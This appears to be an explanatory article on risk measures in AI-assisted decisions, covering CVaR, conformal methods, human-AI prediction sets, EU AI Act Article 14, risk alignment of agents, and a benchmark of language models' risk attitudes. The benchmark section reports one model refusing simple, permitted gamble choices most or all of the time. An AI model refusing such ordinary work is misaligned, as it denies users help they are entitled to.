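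CREDO's limits were valid in all 20 simulated trials, but a version without the conformal step was valid in only about half. Zhou and colleagues also used CREDO to choose which substations a power company in Indiana should upgrade as more homes install solar panels. They ranked decisions by how often each would have been best, with lower ranks being better. CREDO's choices averaged a rank of 1.75, the same as a standard method that optimizes for a single forecast. The conference abstract of *Conformalized Decision Risk Assessment* presents CREDO as a way for people to check their own decisions, but the tests had no human participants.

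CREDO's measure of risk is very different from CVaR. The earlier strategies A, B and C pay 100, 60 and 45 in a normal market, which has a probability of 0.9, and −200, 20 and 45 in a downturn.

| Strategy | Probability that another strategy turns out better | CVaR, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | −200 |
| B | 100% | 20 |
| C | 90% | 45 |

Even with perfect predictions, this measure makes A look safest and B look certain to be a mistake. B is never the best choice in hindsight, because A does better in a normal market and C does better in a downturn. CREDO treats most compromises the same way. In the linear problems it handles most easily, it assigns a risk of 100% to splitting a budget between two projects, or to any other decision that isn't at a corner of the range of options. A manager who reads CREDO's number as the chance of a large loss would reject hedges and accept A.

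The number is more useful as a reason to look for alternatives. To judge A, the manager would also need to know how much worse A could be than the best alternative.

### Revising a person's own list

Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, start from a list of outcomes that a person considers plausible. An AI system removes unlikely outcomes from the list and adds likely ones that the person missed. It has to meet two conditions:

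- When the person's list contains the truth, the system may remove it in at most a share ε of cases.
- When the person's list lacks the truth, the system must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of cases.

Noorani and colleagues prove that the smallest sets that meet both conditions use two probability thresholds. For example, the system might keep any diagnosis on the doctor's list with a probability above 2%, but add a new one only if its probability is above 20%. To set the thresholds, the system splits past cases by whether the doctor's list included the correct diagnosis, then calibrates on each group separately.

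In one test, the lists came from recorded human labels for noisy images. The two most common labels for each image included the correct one 80% of the time. After the system revised the lists, they included the correct label 90% of the time and averaged 1.49 labels. Lists made by the AI system alone averaged 1.65 labels and included the correct label about as often.

The reported coverage fits a 5% limit on wrong removals and a 70% target for recovering missed answers, since 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.90. Out of 100 images, the system would then remove a correct answer about 4 times and add a missing correct answer about 14 times. The removals correspond to wrong overrides and the additions to correct ones, with the AI system reviewing the person.

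A better AI model needed much shorter lists to include the correct diagnosis about as often. In a medical test with synthetic patient records, lists of one diagnosis contained the correct one 71% of the time. GPT-5 raised this to 91% with an average of 1.59 diagnoses per list, while the older GPT-4o needed an average of 2.84 to reach 90%.

Nobody worked with the system live. A rule-based program produced the "human" lists in the medical test, and those in a third test were correct answers with random errors added. People might also write their lists differently once they know a system will revise them. Noorani and colleagues have an online version that adjusts its thresholds for this, and they tested it by switching the recorded lists from two labels to three.

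Both conditions treat all errors alike. If one of the 4 correct answers that the system removes is a cancer diagnosis, the method counts that error the same as removing a rash diagnosis. Someone also still has to choose an action from the final list.

### Showing people the tail

None of the experiments described here gave people a CVaR, a VaR or any other tail figure beside an AI recommendation. So they can't show whether a manager who sees "70 on average, −200 in the worst tenth of cases" would catch more errors than one who sees only "70". The first manager might question the −200, but she might also reject good strategies because a large loss attracts her attention.

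An experiment could test this by randomly assigning managers to see the average alone, the average with CVaR, or the full list of outcomes. Some recommendations would contain planted errors, such as a missing disaster or a wrong probability. The experimenter would count correct and wrong overrides and record the time taken.

The planted errors should include some that make the CVaR itself wrong, such as an overlooked risk that a supplier will go bankrupt. In those cases, showing managers a reassuring CVaR could make them less likely to object.

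To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in the share of errors caught, such an experiment would need each group to review about 290 wrong recommendations. If one recommendation in twenty were wrong, each group would have to make about 5,800 decisions, and more if each manager made many of them. Planting more errors would reduce the number of decisions needed, but it could also make the managers more suspicious than they would be at work.

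### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. These include systems for certain uses listed in the Act, such as ranking job applicants or judging whether someone qualifies for a loan, and AI in some products that EU safety law already covers. A retailer's system for ordering stock would not normally count as high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

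- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Amendments that entered into force on July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

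The article doesn't prescribe a selection rule. An employer could use a system that ranks applicants by expected utility, CVaR or something else, as long as the overseer can do what the article requires. The article also doesn't require prediction sets or tail figures, or set a target for how many errors an overseer must catch.

The experiments are still relevant to how a provider might comply. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a single confident suggestion can lead people away from the right answer, which is the over-reliance that Article 14 addresses. If there is no single correct way to use a prediction set, as Hullman and colleagues argue, the requirement to interpret output correctly is hard to apply to one. A provider could deal with this by stating what the coverage means and which decision rule the set is designed for.

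Forcing people to choose from a set conflicts most clearly with the article. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that this restriction improved performance, but it prevents an overseer from overriding a set that lacks the right answer. A provider could keep the set as the default and let the overseer choose outside it after giving a reason. It would take another experiment to find out whether that would prevent enough wrong overrides without discouraging correct ones.

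## Whose attitude to risk the rule should express

Article 14 leaves the selection rule open, so someone has to choose it and its settings, and they can't do so from data alone. Two managers could agree on every payoff and probability of strategies A, B and C and still want different tail shares (β). If one set β below about 0.27 and the other set it above 0.65, CVaR would recommend C to the first and A to the second, and no later sales figures would show which of them had the right β. The same is true of α, the share of cases in which a guarantee may fail, and of penalty weights like those in TRUST-ESD, which determine how much profit a firm gives up to reduce risk. Even if the weights are tuned on past results, someone must still decide how heavily the tuning should count losses.

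### Four candidates

Suppose a chain of 500 shops uses an AI system to recommend strategies to its shop managers. A manager who would lose her job over a loss of 200, but would get nothing extra for a gain of 100, will want a small β and strategy C. The chain's owners receive the total from all the shops, and if the shops' results are independent, strategy A will almost certainly earn them more. A shop's staff could lose their jobs if it closes, but they have no say in its strategy. The system's developer chooses the default β, which many customers may never change.

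The manager knows her shop and answers for the result, but her fear of being fired is a poor reason for the chain to earn less. The owners bear the financial loss, though not the harm to anyone else. The developer can see how the system performs for many customers but doesn't know how large a loss any of them could survive.

The people affected have a claim too. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) argues that people who depend on someone else's decisions about an AI system can be wronged or harmed if the decision maker neglects responsibilities toward them. But a smaller β doesn't necessarily protect these people. If the utilities measure only the chain's profit, a strategy that cuts losses in a downturn by dismissing staff has a better CVaR. To protect the staff, the chain would have to include their losses in the utilities or exclude some strategies.

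### Matching an AI agent to its user

In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) ask what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for a user with little supervision. They wrote the report for Rethink Priorities, a research organization, with funding from OpenAI. In their opening example, Nate and Kate each value dinner at a popular restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. Each has a 50% chance of a table at the popular restaurant and a guaranteed table at the mediocre one. Nate takes the chance, while Kate chooses the guaranteed table. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds couldn't tell which restaurant to book for each of them.

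How closely the assistant should follow Kate's caution depends on its role. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish a proxy, which represents the user and should copy her attitude to risk, from an off-the-shelf tool, which only has to produce good results and whose attitude the developer may fix or limit. An assistant that answers Kate's email in her name is a proxy. They also use three views that the philosopher Johanna Thoma set out about people who take risks for others:

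- Deferential: adopt the attitude of the person you act for.
- Required: adopt one particular attitude, whatever either of you prefers.
- Permissive: adopt any reasonable attitude, including your own.

In a system that recommends strategies, deference would mean letting the user set β. A permissive design might let the developer choose the default within reasonable limits. The Basel Committee's tail share of 0.025 is an example of a required setting, since every bank that uses its own models must apply it, however much risk its managers are willing to take.

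The choice among these views depends partly on why people care about risk. Suppose a financial adviser bets a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client's caution was only a means of getting money, she has lost nothing she values. If she also objects to having her savings gambled, the adviser has wronged her even though she is richer. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that the second attitude supports deference, while the first leaves room for the other two views.

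The main practical reason to defer to the user's attitude to risk is that most people aren't risk-neutral. In experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues cite, 56–81% of participants were risk-averse and only 13–29% were risk-neutral. A user can also more easily accept responsibility for what an agent does if it takes risks as she would.

Clatterbuck and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that an AI should always copy its user's attitude to risk. A self-driving car shouldn't copy an owner who likes to drive 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. A saver who always chooses the safe investment may end up with too little to retire on. She wants to avoid that too, so her adviser has to decide which of her preferences to follow. Developers have their own interests, because a reckless agent can expose them to legal and reputational harm.

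The case for deference is weaker when a manager reviews each recommendation, because she can refuse one that is too bold. But it still matters, because the labeling experiments suggest that a single confident suggestion can lead people away from their own judgement.

### One decision or thousands

Thoma (2022) argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right amount of caution depends on whom a machine acts for. An artificial agent that can't bear moral responsibility acts as a "moral proxy" for humans. It could stand in for the person who would otherwise have made the individual decision, such as a car's owner, or for someone who controls many decisions at once, such as a designer or regulator.

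One of Thoma's examples is an automated rescue center that can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Designers usually build a system to maximize the expected value of its objective. If that objective is the number of lives saved, the center will choose the second accident, where it saves 1.5 people on average. Thoma thinks many people would choose to save the one person for certain, and that this choice is neither irrational nor immoral. On this view, a center that stands in for a human coordinator should be able to act as cautiously as the coordinator would.

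A designer, however, chooses a policy for many accidents. Across a hundred independent cases, the safe option saves 100 people, while the gamble saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma considers it unreasonable to insist on the safe option at that scale.

For a single rescue, CVaR also selects the safe option at any tail share β below 0.75. For the total over a hundred rescues, it also selects the gamble, which has a CVaR of about 119 lives even at β = 0.05. As with the hundred orders, the choice depends on how many decisions β covers.

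Her other example shows that CVaR doesn't always match human caution. A self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Staying in its lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing that person, and changing lanes carries a 0.1% chance of a crash that kills two people in another car. Thoma expects many people to stay in the lane to rule out killing two. Over 100,000 such cases, staying would kill 300 people on average and changing lanes 200. For a single case, CVaR favors staying only if the tail share β is below 0.002. Above that, changing lanes also has the lower average number of deaths in the tail.

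The argument for the designer's view assumes that the cases are independent, which is false if the same sensor fault affects every car. It also assumes that the designer must apply one policy to all the cases, and that it makes sense to add up the results, so that a gain in one case can make up for a loss in another. Adding them up is plausible for lives saved by a public service, but much less so for separate firms that follow the same advice, since they don't share their gains.

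Users can object that the designer's policy doesn't benefit them. Thoma notes that her cases differ from a traffic jam, where every driver gains if all follow a common rule. In her cases, the policy doesn't change any user's odds or possible outcomes, and a cautious user just gets a bolder choice than she would have made. Because people can reasonably disagree about risk, this supports giving users their own risk settings. If that isn't possible, a designer could build in the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable.

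Thoma replies that designers who defer to users knowingly accept a policy that will almost certainly have worse results overall. She concludes that both answers have serious drawbacks, and that the conflict makes it hard for designers and users to share responsibility. It seems unfair to blame a driver for a choice that makes sense only when applied to 100,000 cars, or a designer for the total deaths that result from respecting each driver's caution.

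The designer's attitude to risk fits best when one body, such as an ambulance service or the owner of 500 shops, is responsible for the combined result. When each person has to live with a single result, as a patient choosing a treatment or the owner of one shop does, the user's attitude fits best. If a chain wants its managers to choose as its owners would, it also has to stop punishing them for one bad month.

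### The attitudes of language models

If a language model picks the strategy, its tendencies determine how much risk the user takes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) tested these tendencies with a game in which the model chooses between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. They varied the sure amount from 5 to 15, presented each amount 50 times, and estimated the model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it would pick the gamble half the time. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a certainty equivalent well below 10 indicates caution.

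OpenAI's full-size models became less cautious over time. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The smaller versions changed less regularly but also ended close to risk neutrality.

Mikaelson and colleagues describe an estimate of 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality, although the gamble is worth 10 on average. The estimate is probably lower because the sure amounts are a whole token apart. A risk-neutral model chooses the gamble over a sure 9 and is indifferent between the gamble and a sure 10. If it always takes the sure 10, the estimate falls about midway between 9 and 10. However, the result is also consistent with a slightly cautious model that values the gamble at 9.2. Offering sure amounts between 9 and 10 would distinguish the two.

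The trend doesn't seem to come from better arithmetic. Mikaelson and colleagues compared older and newer models from seven families and found that most of the older ones had usually calculated the average correctly but let the details of the situation override it. When the models did choose the higher average, GPT-4o ignored the situation entirely in 35% of its answers, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they decided.

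Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the main exception among the leading models, was more cautious when it chose for a person, while GPT-5.6 showed no difference.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, for itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

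Even these cautious models are less risk-averse than the usual CVaR rules. A certainty equivalent of 7.98 corresponds to CVaR with a tail share β of about 0.83. At β = 0.5 or below, the gamble's CVaR is zero, so any positive sure amount ranks above it.

Opus 5 was also strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one, it preferred making 14 of every 100 decisions without human review to an even chance of making 80 or 10. It explained that it didn't value independence for its own sake, and that oversight could catch its errors.

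The paper's figures show that Opus 5 gave less stable answers than the other three models in the test, although its text describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the other leading models. The standard deviation was 0.312 tokens for Opus 5 and at most 0.034 for the others, and a larger value means less stability. Presenting the sure amounts together instead of separately also moved Opus 5's certainty equivalent by about 1.5 tokens, but didn't affect the others'.

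Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it often refused to answer. It refused every time when the tokens were for itself, and 69% of the time when the tokens were for a person and had no stated value. The researchers describe these refusals as more extreme risk aversion, but refusing to choose is different from choosing the sure amount. In the scenario about human review, the model refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first, which suggests it was reacting to the wording.

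The newer models weren't risk-neutral in every setting. In gambles over dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol was neutral when the average payoff was $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average for certainty. Opus 5 would give up about 5% at the lower stakes and 15% at the higher. When choosing for a teachers' pension fund, GPT-5.6 Sol preferred a sure return of 5.5% a year to an even chance of 12% or 2%. All the gambles had even odds, so the study doesn't show how the models treat a rare disaster. It also doesn't show whether their answers predict what they do as agents.

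### What a risk-neutral default means for advice

Suppose a retailer gives a language model the payoffs and probabilities of strategies A, B and C and asks which is best. A model that maximizes the average payoff will pick A. It will give the same advice to a retailer with 10,000 in the bank as to one with 250, for whom log utility ranks A last. Thoma points out that building risk neutrality into artificial agents tacitly adopts the designer's view, whether or not anyone has argued for that view.

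Upgrading the model can also change a firm's attitude to risk without anyone deciding to change it. By the estimates above, GPT-4.1 would usually take a sure 8 tokens over the gamble and GPT-5.1 would not.

The firm can avoid much of this by using the model only to predict outcomes and applying an explicit rule to its predictions. A risk-neutral model may even suit that arrangement, because a cautious one might lower its predictions to allow for risk, which the rule would then count again. But if the model also draws up the list of strategies, it may leave out C because C has the lowest average, and the rule then cannot select C at any β. Mikaelson and colleagues tested how models choose between given options, not which options they propose, so the size of this problem is unknown.

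### Eliciting β from choices

One way to set β is to infer it from a person's choices between gambles. In Holt and Laury's list, the person chooses between two bets in each of ten rows. The safer bet pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is the same for both bets and rises from 10% in the first row to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer bet in the first four rows and the riskier one after that.

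If a person ranks the dollar amounts by CVaR, taking the safer bet six times implies a tail share β between about 0.54 and 0.72. Anyone with a β below about 0.18 takes it nine times, so the list can't distinguish a β of 0.05 from one of 0.15. A firm choosing between those values would need questions about rarer losses.

The answers may also not carry over to real decisions. Choices about a few dollars are a weak guide to a decision about a shop's annual budget. Clatterbuck and colleagues report large inconsistencies between people, methods and contexts. They also cite a study of farmers in India who became more risk-averse as the stakes rose, in some cases to more than a month's income.

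Setting β from such answers can also count caution twice if the system's utilities already allow for the falling value of extra money. The wording of the questions can affect the result too, because people tend to be more cautious when a question describes the gamble as giving up a sure amount. And a manager who knows what the questions are for can answer them to favor the strategy she already wants.

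### Starting from the largest tolerable loss

A firm may find it easier to say what loss it couldn't survive. Suppose it has 150 in reserve and will accept at most a 2% chance of losing more than that. Strategy A has a 10% chance of losing 200, so the limit rules it out. The firm can then choose the remaining strategy with the highest average, which is B. If it instead ranked the strategies by CVaR with a tail share of 0.02, it would choose C. Both choices are consistent with what the firm said about ruin, so it also has to decide whether to use the 2% as a limit or as the tail share for a ranking.

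A limit gives people a reason to adjust the forecast. Someone who wants A could argue that the chance of the loss is 1.9% instead of 10%, and A would pass. A limit on CVaR has the same problem. If the worst 2% of cases must average no worse than −150, A passes once its predicted chance of loss falls to about 1.6%.

The period over which risk is measured also matters. A 2% chance of ruin each month adds up to about 22% over a year if the months are independent. A firm's owners may also be able to tolerate a much larger loss than its staff or suppliers can.

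α may be easier to judge as a count than as a percentage. With 1,000 recommendations a year, α = 0.05 allows about 50 to fall short of their certificates by any amount.

### Showing how the recommendation changes with β

A system could also show the reviewer which strategy ranks first at each level of β, instead of choosing a single level. If the same strategy ranks first at every level that anyone in the firm would defend, people there don't need to agree on β. If the recommendation changes with β, as it does among A, B and C, the reviewer can see that her choice depends on her attitude to risk.

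However, the range shown can influence the reviewer's decision. A chart that runs from 0.05 to 0.25 would show C ranked first throughout and make the recommendation look more secure than it is. Every point on the chart also relies on the same predictions, so if the system has overlooked a danger, such as the bankruptcy of C's supplier, the chart will only make her more confident.

A reviewer can also pick the strategy she likes and then choose a β that justifies it. A firm could make this harder by recording β before anyone sees the recommendation and requiring a written reason for any later change. That would give an auditor a record to check, but it wouldn't stop a manager who already knows which values of β favor which strategy from setting β to get the one he wants.
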